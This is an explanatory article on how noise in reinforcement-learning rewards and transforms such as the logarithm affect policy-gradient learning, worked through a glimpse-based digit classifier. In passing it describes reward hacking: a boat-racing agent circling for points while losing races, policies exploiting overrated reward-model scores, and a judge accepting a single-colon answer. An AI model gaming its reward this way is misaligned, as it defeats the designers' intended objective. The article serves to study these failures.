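# Reward noise and reward transformations: bias, variance, information and the policies that result

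## Where reward noise comes from and how a policy learns from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its average reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Many other tasks, such as answering a question helpfully or searching an image efficiently, have no built-in score, so another program has to estimate how well the agent did. This estimate contains errors. Engineers often transform it before training on it, for example by taking its logarithm or capping large values. The transformation can shrink or magnify the errors, and it can also reduce the differences in reward between good and bad behaviour that the agent learns from.

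The running example is an agent that identifies a handwritten digit by looking at one small part of an image at a time. In *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014) built a network that never processes a whole image at full resolution. It looks at a small region (a "glimpse"), updates an internal memory, picks the next place to look, and finally names the digit. In *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a simpler version on images of 60 by 60 pixels, each containing one digit and four fragments of other digits as clutter. Each glimpse covers 4 by 4 pixels, or 16 of the image's 3,600. The agent gets eighteen moves and isn't told where to look.

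Mnih and colleagues gave this agent a reward of 1 for naming the right digit and 0 otherwise. This reward is coarse because it ignores how confident the classifier is. With ten possible digits, the classifier can rank the right one first with a confidence of only 15 per cent, and the agent gets the same reward as it would at 99 per cent. From here on, the example instead rewards the agent with the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct digit after the last glimpse.

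### From rewards to a better policy

A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It gives every available action a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $a$ is the action, $s$ is what the agent has seen so far, and $\theta$ denotes the network's adjustable parameters. A trajectory is one complete run. In the example, it consists of the places where the agent looked and what it saw there. Because the policy involves chance, the same image can produce many different trajectories with different rewards. The expected reward is the average of these rewards, weighted by the probability of each trajectory. The goal of training is to increase it.

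The policy gradient is the direction of change in $\theta$ that raises the expected reward fastest. Nobody can compute it exactly for the digit reader, because that would mean running every possible sequence of glimpses. Williams (1992) showed in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* how to estimate it from a sample, using a family of algorithms he named REINFORCE.

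The expected reward is a sum, over trajectories, of probability times reward. Changing $\theta$ changes the probabilities. Now, the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the whole sum is again an average over trajectories, this time of the reward times the gradient of the log-probability. Sampling can estimate an average. The logarithm helps in another way too, since it turns the probability of a trajectory, which is a long product, into a sum of separate terms. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes through these terms one by one: those that describe the environment do not contain $\theta$ and drop out, and only the policy's own choices remain. The agent therefore needs no model of how its environment works. The result, with one refinement, is

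$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (R_i - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

where $N$ is the number of sampled trajectories, $R_i$ is the reward of trajectory $i$, and $T$ is the number of actions in it. The last factor is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. A trajectory whose reward exceeds $b$ makes all of its actions more likely, and a trajectory whose reward falls short of $b$ makes them all less likely. In the digit example one number at the end has to do for all eighteen moves, the useful and the useless alike.

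The refinement is the baseline, $b$. Suppose the agent makes a single choice between a left patch worth 0.6 and a right patch worth 0.4, and its only parameter is the probability of going left, currently 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is then 2 for a left move and −2 for a right move. Without a baseline, a sampled left move gives an estimate of 1.2 and a sampled right move gives −0.8. Their average is the true gradient, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, but both estimates are far from it and the second has the wrong sign. With $b = 0.5$, the estimate is (0.6 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.2 for a left move and (0.4 − 0.5) × (−2) = 0.2 for a right move.

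So a baseline leaves the average estimate unchanged and can greatly reduce the scatter. The one condition, stated in Williams's theorem, is that the baseline must not depend on the action the agent sampled. Mnih and colleagues train their baseline to predict the reward the agent can expect from its current position. A simpler choice is the average reward of several trajectories from the same starting point. Strictly, that average breaks the condition because it includes the trajectory's own reward, but this does little harm. Lambert's algebra shows that the result is a constant factor smaller than the unbiased estimate, which leaves each trajectory's own reward out of its baseline.

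Real problems are messier than the two-patch problem. Even with perfect rewards, the estimate varies a lot because of the eighteen random moves and the small sample. Errors in the reward are an additional source of inaccuracy.

### Intended reward, observed reward and noise

The intended reward, $r^*$, is the reward the designer would give with perfect knowledge. The observed reward, $r$, is the reward the agent receives, before any transformation. Reward noise is the difference, $r - r^*$.

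Noise here means any error in the reward, including one that repeats exactly. Bias is the average of the noise for a given outcome, and variance is the spread of the noise around that average. The left patch, for example, has an intended reward of 0.6. A classifier that outputs 0.9 half the time and 0.3 half the time has a bias of zero and a variance of 0.09. A classifier that always outputs 0.3 has a bias of −0.3 and a variance of zero. In practice, a classifier with fixed parameters normally returns the same number for the same glimpses, so "a given outcome" often has to mean a group of trajectories that should receive the same reward, with the average taken over the group.

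Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Training in Imagination* that independent, zero-mean reward noise leaves the average REINFORCE estimate correct and adds only a bounded amount of variance. They also prove that more sampling cannot remove the error caused by a bias that varies with the agent's behaviour.

### Three kinds of estimated reward

The digit classifier is a discriminator, meaning a classifier that estimates the probability of the correct label from what the agent has observed or done. The intended reward would be the probability that a perfect discriminator gives the correct label based on the same glimpses. If the glimpses showed only an upper loop that could belong to an 8 or a 9, that probability would be about one half. Li and colleagues call this perfect discriminator the oracle discriminator. It is a theoretical ideal, so a trained network has to stand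 in for it.

That network goes wrong mainly because it learns at the same time as the policy. Early in training, the policy looks at blank background and clutter, so the classifier has little to learn from. Its rewards are then misleading, which keeps the policy from finding the digit. Li and colleagues also criticize the usual training objective for treating the correct label as certain even when a trajectory doesn't contain enough information to identify the digit. The same loop arises when a robot walks round a table to count partly hidden objects, and when an agent learns distinct "skills" for a discriminator to tell apart.

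In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses from a language model, and developers use those preferences to train a reward model that scores new responses. Each trajectory consists of one prompt and one response, and the score usually applies to the whole response. Lambert describes this reward as at best a proxy for the real objective. The preference data are noisy, and models trained this way can pick up side effects such as a bias in the length of their answers. Training makes the problem worse because it pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it overrates. Timor and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the gap between learned and true reward widens as optimisation continues. They class this as a systematic failure and distinguish it from noise that averages out.

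When an answer can be right or wrong, developers may instead use a verifier, which is a program or model that marks the answer as correct (1) or incorrect (0). It might compare a final number with an answer key or run code against a set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects 58 studies of how verifiers fail. A verifier that compares text may reject "0.5" because the key says "1/2". A program can pass all the tests and still have a bug they don't cover. Language models used as judges have approved a response that consisted of a single colon. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts is a false positive, and a right answer that it rejects is a false negative. Each needs its own error rate, because a verifier can make many errors of one kind and few of the other.

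Gupta and Joshi also point out that the intended reward $r^*$ is itself a choice, which applies well beyond verifiers. If the designer cares only about final answers, a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning should receive a reward of 1. If the designer wants sound reasoning, the same 1 is a false positive. The same verifier can therefore have different error rates under different choices of $r^*$, so an error rate means little unless its author says what the reward was for.

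Training language models on rewards often relies on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath paper. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. It works both with pass-or-fail rewards and with a reward model's scores, as in the baseline algorithm of *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

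### What a transformation has to do

A reward transformation is an increasing function $g$ that the designer applies to a score or probability before using it as a reward. Clipping also counts, although it is flat beyond its limits. After a transformation, the noise is $g(r) - g(r^*)$. Li and colleagues write the reward for their digit reader as $g$ of the classifier's probability minus $g$ of the label's prior probability, which is 0.1 for ten equally common digits. The subtracted term is the same for every trajectory, so a baseline absorbs it and the choice of $g$ is what matters.

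Because $g$ is increasing, it keeps any two outcomes in the same order. But it can change which policy is best, even when every reward is exact, because a policy is judged by its average reward. For example, suppose one policy always reaches a probability of 0.5, while another reaches 0.9 half the time and 0.2 the other half. The second has the higher average, 0.55. If the rewards are the logarithms of these probabilities, the averages are about −0.69 for the first policy and −0.86 for the second, so the first is better.

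When the score is noisy, Li and colleagues require $g$ to do two things. It should moderate noise, which means keeping errors in the score from becoming bias and variance in the reward. It should also transmit information, which means preserving the differences between better and worse behaviour so that the agent can learn from them efficiently.

Making a reward less sensitive to noise can also make it less sensitive to real differences between trajectories. With a logarithmic reward, if the intended probability is 0.60 and the classifier reports 0.61, the reward changes by less than 0.02. If the intended probability is 0.02 and the classifier reports 0.01, the reward changes by 0.69. The logarithm is steep near zero, where an untrained agent that has seen little of the digit often gets its rewards. This steepness also helps the agent distinguish between two poor trajectories, which is useful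 if the classifier is reliable at such low probabilities. Capping the reward at 0.5 removes any error when the true and reported probabilities both exceed 0.5, but it also removes any reason to prefer a trajectory with a probability of 0.9 to one with a probability of 0.6.

Scaling down all rewards does not solve the problem, because it shrinks the useful differences as much as the errors. In the plain REINFORCE update, doubling the step size undoes the effect of halving every reward. A transformation can help only if it is flat where the errors are large compared with the differences that matter, and steeper elsewhere.

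Li and colleagues worked this out for one setting, a discriminator that learns together with the policy, and left the fine-tuning of large language models to future work. The two demands also make sense for a reward model's scores, though the errors there need not resemble those of a half-trained classifier. A verifier is a harder case because its verdict takes only two values. Any increasing function just replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers, so a wrong answer that the verifier has accepted still gets the same reward as a right one.

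## Working out whether noise will misdirect the policy or only slow it

Reward noise can lead an agent to learn the wrong behaviour, or it may simply slow learning. More data compensates only for slower learning, so a designer should find out which problem to expect before choosing a transformation.

### What noise adds to the policy gradient

In the REINFORCE estimate, let $u_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the actions in trajectory $i$, and let $\eta_i$ be the noise in its reward. The estimate is then the one the agent would have computed from perfect rewards, plus

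$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \eta_i\, u_i.$$

The average of $u_i$ under the policy is zero because probabilities add up to 1. So if a classifier overrates every trajectory by 0.2, the extra term averages 0.2 times zero, and the expected gradient stays the same. If the baseline is the mean reward of the batch, it also rises by 0.2, and the offset cancels in every gradient estimate.

This works for the digit reader, which always makes eighteen moves and gets one reward at the end. It fails for an agent that receives a reward at every step and can affect how long a run lasts. An extra 0.2 per step adds up to more in a longer run, so the agent learns to prolong its runs.

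Noise that varies but averages zero for every trajectory also leaves the expected gradient correct and only adds variance. If the noise is independent from step to step and doesn't depend on what the agent does, Timor and colleagues put the added variance at no more than

$$\frac{\sigma^2 H W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in each reward, $H$ is the number of steps, $K$ is the number of trajectories, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. $W^2$ measures how strongly single actions pull on the parameters: it is the average, over trajectories, of the largest squared length of any one action's log-probability gradient. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise quadruples the bound, and four times as many trajectories bring it back down.

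The noise has to average zero for each action, which is more than averaging zero over the whole data set. A classifier that overrates one patch by 0.1 and underrates another by 0.1 has no average error across the two, but it is biased about the choice between them. Timor and colleagues give the expected squared error of the gradient estimate under such a bias as

$$\frac{1}{K}\operatorname{Var}[\tilde g^{(1)}] + \lVert \nabla_\theta B(\theta) \rVert^2$$

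where $\tilde g^{(1)}$ is the estimate from one trajectory and $B(\theta)$ is the total bias that the current policy collects on average. Only the variance term shrinks as $K$ grows. The bias term is zero for a constant offset over a fixed number of steps. Otherwise the agent climbs the sum of the intended reward and the bias.

If the bias in the reward never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in either direction, the policy with the highest expected observed reward is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best policy, because the bias can raise the first policy's expected reward by at most $\varepsilon$ and lower the best policy's by at most $\varepsilon$.

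### A two-action example

In the earlier choice between two patches, the left patch is now worth 0.6 and the right one 0.5. Policy networks usually compute a number called a logit for each action and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. With two actions, only the left logit minus the right, $\theta$, matters, and the probability of going left is $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1-\pi$ for a left move and $-\pi$ for a right move.

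If both actions have a probability of 0.5, these gradients are 0.5 and −0.5. With a baseline of 0.55 and perfect rewards, either action gives an estimate of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so one sample is enough to find the gradient. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each estimate, twenty times the gradient. If the noise is normally distributed, an estimate from one sample has the wrong sign 48 per cent of the time.

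Averaging $N$ samples divides the error by $\sqrt{N}$. Reducing the error from 0.5 to 0.0125, half the gradient, takes (0.5 / 0.0125)² = 1,600 samples, and the average still has the wrong sign about 2 per cent of the time. The table shows how the number of samples needed changes with the error in the reward.

| Error in the observed reward | Expected gradient | Error per sample | Samples needed |
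|---|---|---|---|
| Same offset for both patches | 0.025 | 0 | 1 |
| Zero-mean noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 16 |
| Zero-mean noise, standard deviation 1 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 1,600 |
| The same, and right patch overrated by 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.5 | 6,400 |
| The same, and right patch overrated by 0.2 | −0.025 | 0.5 | 1,600, for the wrong direction |

In general, the number of samples is $4\sigma^2 / (\pi(1-\pi)\Delta^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. Halving the gap or doubling the noise quadruples this number. It also depends on the current policy. If the policy goes left only 10 per cent of the time, the 1,600 samples become about 4,400. The agent can spread the samples over many updates instead of collecting them all before the first, because the errors of successive updates partly cancel if the steps are small enough.

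The last two rows show why a designer should measure the bias separately for each kind of behaviour. One way is to score some outcomes of each behaviour with a more trustworthy method, such as careful human rating, and compare the reward's average error across the behaviours the policy has to choose between. Measuring a difference in bias with a standard error of 0.025 takes about 32 trusted ratings per behaviour if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 3,200 if the standard deviation is 1.

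When a reward model's parameters are fixed, its errors can average out over many different responses but not over copies of the same response. As training narrows the range of responses, errors that used to act like variance begin to act like bias.

If the noise averages zero even in cheap ratings, the designer can also choose between many cheap ratings and fewer accurate ones. Timor and colleagues' bound on the variance added by the noise is lowest when the designer minimises the cost of rating one trajectory multiplied by the noise variance at that cost. If accuracy comes from averaging independent raters, doubling the cost halves the variance, so the product doesn't change. More trajectories are still the better purchase if running them costs little, because they also reduce the ordinary randomness of the gradient. If some noise remains however much the designer spends per rating, the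 bound also favours the cheapest ratings.

### Why taking a maximum turns noise into bias

Many algorithms learn values instead of a policy or alongside one. A Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is an estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Q-learning updates it towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is the reward just received plus the highest Q-value in the next state $s'$, discounted by $\gamma$.

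The noise in $r$ averages out in this update if it has zero mean. But some of it ends up in the Q-values, and the next update takes a maximum over them, which tends to select an action whose error is positive. If the two patches have true values of 0.6 and 0.5 and each estimate has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the larger estimate averages about 1.12. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it averages 0.62.

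Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, demonstrated the effect in an environment with only a few states. They added zero-mean noise to the Q-values, not to the rewards. Updates that used the maximum settled above the true optimal values. The noise barely affected updates that averaged over the policy's own actions, because averaging keeps the noise's mean at zero. Without noise, the updates that used the maximum reached the optimal values faster.

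The overestimate grows with the noise and with the number of actions to choose from, so it raises the values of some states more than others. Zero-mean noise thus becomes a bias that can misdirect the agent, whereas raising all values by the same amount would not change the policy. Omura and colleagues start training with something close to the maximum and gradually move to the average. On ten simulated movement tasks, this raised the mean scores of two standard algorithms, TD3 from 493 to 740 and SAC from 658 to 746. They also note that early overestimation can help, since it makes the agent try more actions and correct its mistakes about them.

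### Learning the average reward

An older way to reduce variance is to train on an estimate of the average reward. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate network to predict the observed reward, then used its predictions to update the value function. In a table with one entry per situation, the prediction is the mean of the $N$ rewards seen there, and its variance is $1/N$ of the variance of one reward.

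They tested the method with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm that also learns a value function, on four simulated robots. Without added noise, the reward estimator made results 7.6 per cent worse on average. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.4, it improved them by an average of 176 per cent. Much of that average comes from one robot, HalfCheetah, which improved by 494 per cent.

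The scores in the video game Breakout are easier to interpret. An ordinary algorithm, A2C, scored 252 without noise and only 7 with noise of 0.4, while a random player scores about 2. With the reward estimator, the score fell only from 271 to 210. The noise had zero mean, so the expected gradient still pointed in the right direction, yet A2C had learned almost nothing after ten million steps. When the number of training steps is fixed, noise that only slows learning can look like complete failure. In Pong at the same noise level, however, agents played almost at random with or without the estimator.

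Romoff and colleagues also replaced rewards with zero at random. This multiplies every average reward by the same factor, so the bias depends on the outcome but doesn't change the order of the policies. The estimator made little difference on the robots until at least 90 per cent of the rewards were missing.

The estimator learns the average observed reward, so it reproduces any bias in that average. If the rewards come from a fixed classifier or reward model, the estimator also has no repeated draws to average.

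Designers can test an algorithm's tolerance for variance before a large training run. In *MDP Playground*, Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) built small environments in which the user can add normally distributed reward noise of a chosen size without changing anything else. One complete training run of a simple agent took them about 35 seconds on a single laptop core. This noise has zero mean, so a designer who also wants to test for bias has to add it deliberately.

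### When the errors can be anything

The calculations so far assume that the designer knows something about the errors. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what an agent can achieve without such knowledge. One of their examples is a boat-racing agent that collected high rewards by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. Averaging can't help here, because the observed reward is wrong in the same way on every lap.

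An agent's regret is how much less intended reward it collects than an agent that knows the true situation. If every error is possible in every state, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with another in which every state's intended reward is $1-r$ instead of $r$, and the errors differ so that the observed rewards are identical. The agent behaves the same way in both worlds, so whatever intended reward it gains in one it loses in the other.

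Reward errors can misdirect a policy even when there are few of them. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases where at most two states are corrupt, the agent can move freely between states, and many states have high intended rewards. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the agent's worst-case long-run regret was still 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step. An agent that reasoned about which rewards might be false did no better than one that took them at face value.

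An agent normally learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so it has no other evidence that could reveal a falsely high reward. Letting the agent learn about a state while in other states can solve this, for example through a human evaluation that it receives elsewhere. If at most $q$ states distort what the agent observes there, it can learn every intended reward as long as it can observe each one from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states. With more than $2q$ states, a majority vote is always right. Under these conditions, the average regret of an agent that reasons about corruption falls to zero.

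Everitt and colleagues consider this assumption natural for faulty sensors, whose error depends on where the agent is when it observes. It suits mistaken human judgements less well. Three reward models trained on the same preference data may all overrate long answers, in which case their majority vote would too. An increasing transformation doesn't help either, because it can't move a falsely high reward below a lower one.

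### Errors that speed up learning

Not every bias is harmful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that some errors make the intended reward rise faster than training on the intended reward itself. The reason is that a policy gradient favours outputs that are already likely. In their simplest model, each output has its own logit, which grows at the rate

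$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of output $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $V$ is the policy's current average reward. A very good output that the policy rarely produces can therefore lose to a mediocre one that it produces often.

For example, suppose the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and 69 poor ones −1, the values used in their simulations. The policy produces the mediocre output 30 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time, so the average reward is −0.44. The best output's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, and the mediocre output's at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as fast. The probability of the best output therefore falls, even though its reward is the highest. Once the policy produces the mediocre output almost every time, the gradient nearly vanishes and training stalls.

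If the mediocre output also gets a reward of −1, the average drops to −0.98. Only the best output is then above average, so its probability rises from the start. The error is large and depends on the action, but it keeps the best output ranked first and stops the policy from favoring the mediocre one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

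The same mechanism makes other errors harmful. If a poor but common output mistakenly receives a mediocre reward, the policy can stall on it, even though the best output still has the highest observed reward. So a designer should check the rewards given to outputs the policy already produces often, as well as whether the best output still has the highest reward.

The proof covers a single prompt, a simple softmax policy and exact gradients, so it leaves out sampling noise. To test the idea on a language model, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the instructions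 were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

In some cases with unequal instructions, however, the model learned both quickly with partial credit, while the all-or-nothing reward failed. An all-or-nothing reward also gives the model nothing to learn from if it never follows both instructions by chance. The result is a reason to check how often the model already succeeds, but it doesn't show that partial credit is worse in general.

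Shang and colleagues identify some reward errors as roughly neutral. An output whose observed reward is below the policy's initial average usually loses probability anyway, so its exact reward matters little unless it is actually the best output. Errors on very unlikely outputs also have little effect, although the guarantee of this weakens quickly as training gets longer. They used these ideas to adjust the usual accuracy measure for reward models, then trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The adjusted measure was typically better at predicting which reward model would give the largest improvement, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

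## Calculating the bias and variance of a transformed reward

A classifier whose errors average zero can still give the agent a reward that is too low on average, because a curved transformation magnifies errors in one direction more than in the other. Li and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the resulting bias and variance. The formula works well when the classifier's error is small compared with the probability being estimated, so it is least reliable early in training, when the errors do the most harm.

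### From classifier error to reward error

For a given sequence of glimpses, let $p$ be the probability that the oracle discriminator assigns to the correct digit, and let $q$ be the trained classifier's estimate of $p$. In the earlier notation, $p$ is the intended reward $r^*$ and $q$ is the observed reward $r$. The classifier's error is $d = q - p$. The noise after the transformation is $g(q) - g(p)$, because the fixed prior term cancels.

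Close to $p$, the graph of $g$ is almost a straight line with a slight bend. A second-order Taylor expansion describes it with the slope $g'(p)$ and the curvature $g''(p)$, which is the rate at which the slope changes:

$$g(q) - g(p) \;\approx\; g'(p)\,d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g''(p)\,d^2$$

Averaging over $d$ while holding $p$ fixed gives the bias:

$$\mathbb{E}[g(q) - g(p)] \;\approx\; g'(p)\,\mathbb{E}[d] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g''(p)\,\mathbb{E}[d^2]$$

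The first term is the classifier's bias multiplied by the slope. The second term remains even if the classifier has no bias. Since $d^2$ is never negative, overestimates and underestimates both move the average in the same direction.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the two variances plus twice the covariance, which gives

$$\operatorname{Var}[g(q) - g(p)] \;\approx\; g'(p)^2\operatorname{Var}[d] + \tfrac{1}{4}\,g''(p)^2\operatorname{Var}[d^2] + g'(p)\,g''(p)\operatorname{Cov}[d, d^2]$$

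When the errors are small, the first term is usually by far the largest. Li and colleagues assume that $d$ is symmetric around zero. A large $d^2$ is then as likely to come from a positive $d$ as from a negative one, so the covariance is zero and the last term disappears.

The identity, $g(x) = x$, has a slope of 1 and no curvature, so its bias is exactly $\mathbb{E}[d]$ and its variance is exactly $\operatorname{Var}[d]$. Li and colleagues call this the linear reward.

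The logarithm has a slope of $1/p$ and a curvature of $-1/p^2$. If $\mathbb{E}[d] = 0$, its bias is about $-\mathbb{E}[d^2]/(2p^2)$ and the leading part of its variance is $\operatorname{Var}[d]/p^2$, so halving $p$ quadruples both.

Li and colleagues also tried $g(x) = x^6$, which is almost flat near 0 and steep near 1. Its first derivative at $p$ is $6p^5$ and its second is $30p^4$, so when $\mathbb{E}[d] = 0$, the bias is about $15p^4\,\mathbb{E}[d^2]$ and the leading term of the variance is $36p^{10}\operatorname{Var}[d]$.

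### Why the average log reward comes out too low

The logarithm is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards, so a straight line between any two points on the graph lies below it. Suppose the oracle probability is 0.1 and the classifier outputs 0.05 half the time and 0.15 the other half. The average of the two log rewards is the midpoint of the line joining them, which is below the logarithm of 0.1, so the bias is negative. This is an example of Jensen's inequality: for a concave function, the average of the transformed values is at most the transform of the average. A convex function such as $x^6$ bends upwards, so its bias is positive. A sigmoid is convex below its midpoint and concave above it, so its bias changes sign.

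Jensen's inequality requires only that the estimate be positive and correct on average, so it applies without a Taylor expansion or symmetry. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) adds that the logarithm of such an estimate exceeds the true logarithm by $b$ or more with a probability of at most $e^{-b}$. A log reward is therefore too high by 3 or more at most 5 per cent of the time. There is no similar limit on underestimates, because the logarithm falls without bound as $q$ approaches zero.

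The table compares the exact results with the approximation when the classifier is 0.05 too high half the time and 0.05 too low the other half.

| Reward | Oracle probability | Exact bias | Approximate bias | Exact variance | Approximate variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0.1 | −0.144 | −0.125 | 0.302 | 0.250 |
| Logarithm | 0.5 | −0.005 | −0.005 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Logarithm | 0.9 | −0.0015 | −0.0015 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
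| Linear | 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| $x^6$ | 0.1 | 0.000005 | 0.000004 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| $x^6$ | 0.5 | 0.0024 | 0.0023 | 0.00009 | 0.00009 |
| $x^6$ | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

For the first row, the two log rewards differ from the intended one by ln 1.5 = 0.405 and ln 0.5 = −0.693. These differences average −0.144, and each lies 0.549 from that average, so the variance is 0.302.

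Li and colleagues describe $x^6$ as having a small bias and variance, which is true at the low probabilities an untrained agent usually gets. But the slope of $x^6$ exceeds 1 once $p$ is above about 0.70, and at 0.9 its variance is 13 times that of the linear reward. An agent trained on $x^6$ would get its noisiest rewards late in training, unless the classifier had become much more accurate by then.

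At $p = 0.1$ the log reward has about 120 times the variance of the linear reward. This ratio overstates the harm, because the logarithm also magnifies real differences. Its slope at $p = 0.1$ is 10, so raising $p$ by 0.01 adds about 0.1 to the log reward. The standard deviation of the noise is 0.55, which is 5.5 times that improvement. For the linear reward, the standard deviation is 5 times the improvement, which is only slightly better.

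The logarithm hurts learning when a batch contains both weak and strong trajectories. Raising $p$ from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12 to the log reward, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the noise on a trajectory at 0.1. The errors on the weak trajectories can therefore obscure what the agent could learn from the strong ones. With the linear reward, the same improvement is twice the standard deviation of the noise at every $p$ in the table.

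The bias can also make the agent prefer the worse of two behaviours. Suppose one place to look has an oracle probability of 0.20, but the classifier reports either 0.05 or 0.35 there. Another has an oracle probability of 0.15, and the classifier reports either 0.14 or 0.16. The average log rewards, leaving out the prior term, are −2.02 and −1.90, so the agent learns to look at the second place, which is less informative. The linear reward ranks the two places correctly, with averages of 0.20 and 0.15.

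If several independent estimates of the same probability are available, the designer should average them before taking the logarithm. Averaging the log rewards instead would reduce the variance and leave the bias as it was. *Planning under Noise with Neural Operators* (2026) gives the bias of the logarithm of a sample mean as approximately

$$-\frac{s^2}{2N\mu^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of estimates, and $\mu$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of a single one. This is the formula of Li and colleagues with the mean squared error divided by $N$. In the example at $p = 0.1$, averaging ten estimates would shrink the bias from −0.144 to about −0.013. The designer can remove most of the rest by adding $\hat s^2/(2N\hat\mu^2)$, calculated from the sample's own mean and variance. The proof assumes that the estimates are independent and never fall below some fixed positive number. Classifiers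 trained on the same images are unlikely to be independent.

### When the error is large compared with the probability

The bias and variance of the logarithm depend only on the relative error $d/p$, so an error of 0.05 at $p = 0.1$ has the same effect as an error of 0.25 at $p = 0.5$. For relative errors of 10 per cent, the approximation in the table is within about 1 per cent of the exact values. At 50 per cent, it understates the bias by 13 per cent and the variance by 17 per cent.

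The approximation gets much worse for larger errors. If the classifier outputs 0.4 where the oracle probability is 0.1, the log reward is too high by ln 4 = 1.39, but the second-order formula gives 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, which has the wrong sign. Adding more terms wouldn't help, because the Taylor series of the logarithm diverges when $d$ is larger than $p$.

Such errors also can't be symmetric. The classifier's output is a probability, so $q$ is never negative and $d$ is never below $-p$. A symmetric error with zero mean therefore can't exceed $p$ in either direction. If the classifier sometimes reports 0.4 at $p = 0.1$ but is correct on average, its underestimates must be smaller and more frequent. For example, it could report 0.4 20 per cent of the time and 0.025 the other 80 per cent. The log reward then has a bias of −0.83 and a variance of 1.23.

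In this case the approximation gives a bias of −1.13. The leading term alone gives a variance of 2.25, but all three terms together give 0.04, because the covariance that Li and colleagues set to zero is now large and cancels almost everything else. The same difficulty arises in climate statistics. *Quantile-based bias correction and uncertainty quantification of extreme event attribution statements* (2016) warns that a Taylor approximation for the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities performs poorly when the estimate is skewed. This is a particular concern when the probability in the denominator is small, because its estimate can't fall below zero.

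A task with many labels reaches this region sooner. With 128 labels, an uninformative trajectory has an oracle probability of 1/128, or 0.008, and an overestimate of 0.05 is more than six times as large. Li and colleagues expect the log reward to be noisier on such tasks for this reason, and they are right about the direction even where the formula's numbers are wrong. A designer with a sample of classifier outputs and trusted values of $p$ can skip the expansion and instead transform each $q$, subtract $g(p)$, and take the mean and variance for each kind of outcome.

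### Whether the classifier's errors average zero

The linear reward is unbiased only if the classifier is. Li and colleagues tested this condition on the digit reader. They had no oracle discriminator, so they used the classifier from a fully trained model as the reference. At four points in a training run that took about 1,200 epochs to converge, they drew 1,000 random test samples and subtracted the fully trained classifier's probability from the current classifier's. The mean difference was close to zero each time. The differences were nearly symmetric except at the beginning, when the network was still moving away from its random initial weights.

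That exception covers early training, the stage they designed the reward for, because they expect noise to do the most harm then. The finished classifier is also a doubtful oracle for early trajectories, since it learned mostly from a competent policy's glimpses and its probabilities may be inaccurate for glimpses of blank background.

The check also pools all the samples, so opposite biases at different values of $p$ can cancel. Suppose an underconfident classifier reports 0.15 whenever $p$ is 0.1 and 0.85 whenever $p$ is 0.9, and the two cases are equally common. The pooled errors are symmetric around zero, but the difference in linear reward between a bad trajectory and a good one shrinks from 0.8 to 0.7. The log reward at $p = 0.1$ is too high by 0.41, whereas the formula predicts that zero-mean errors make it too low.

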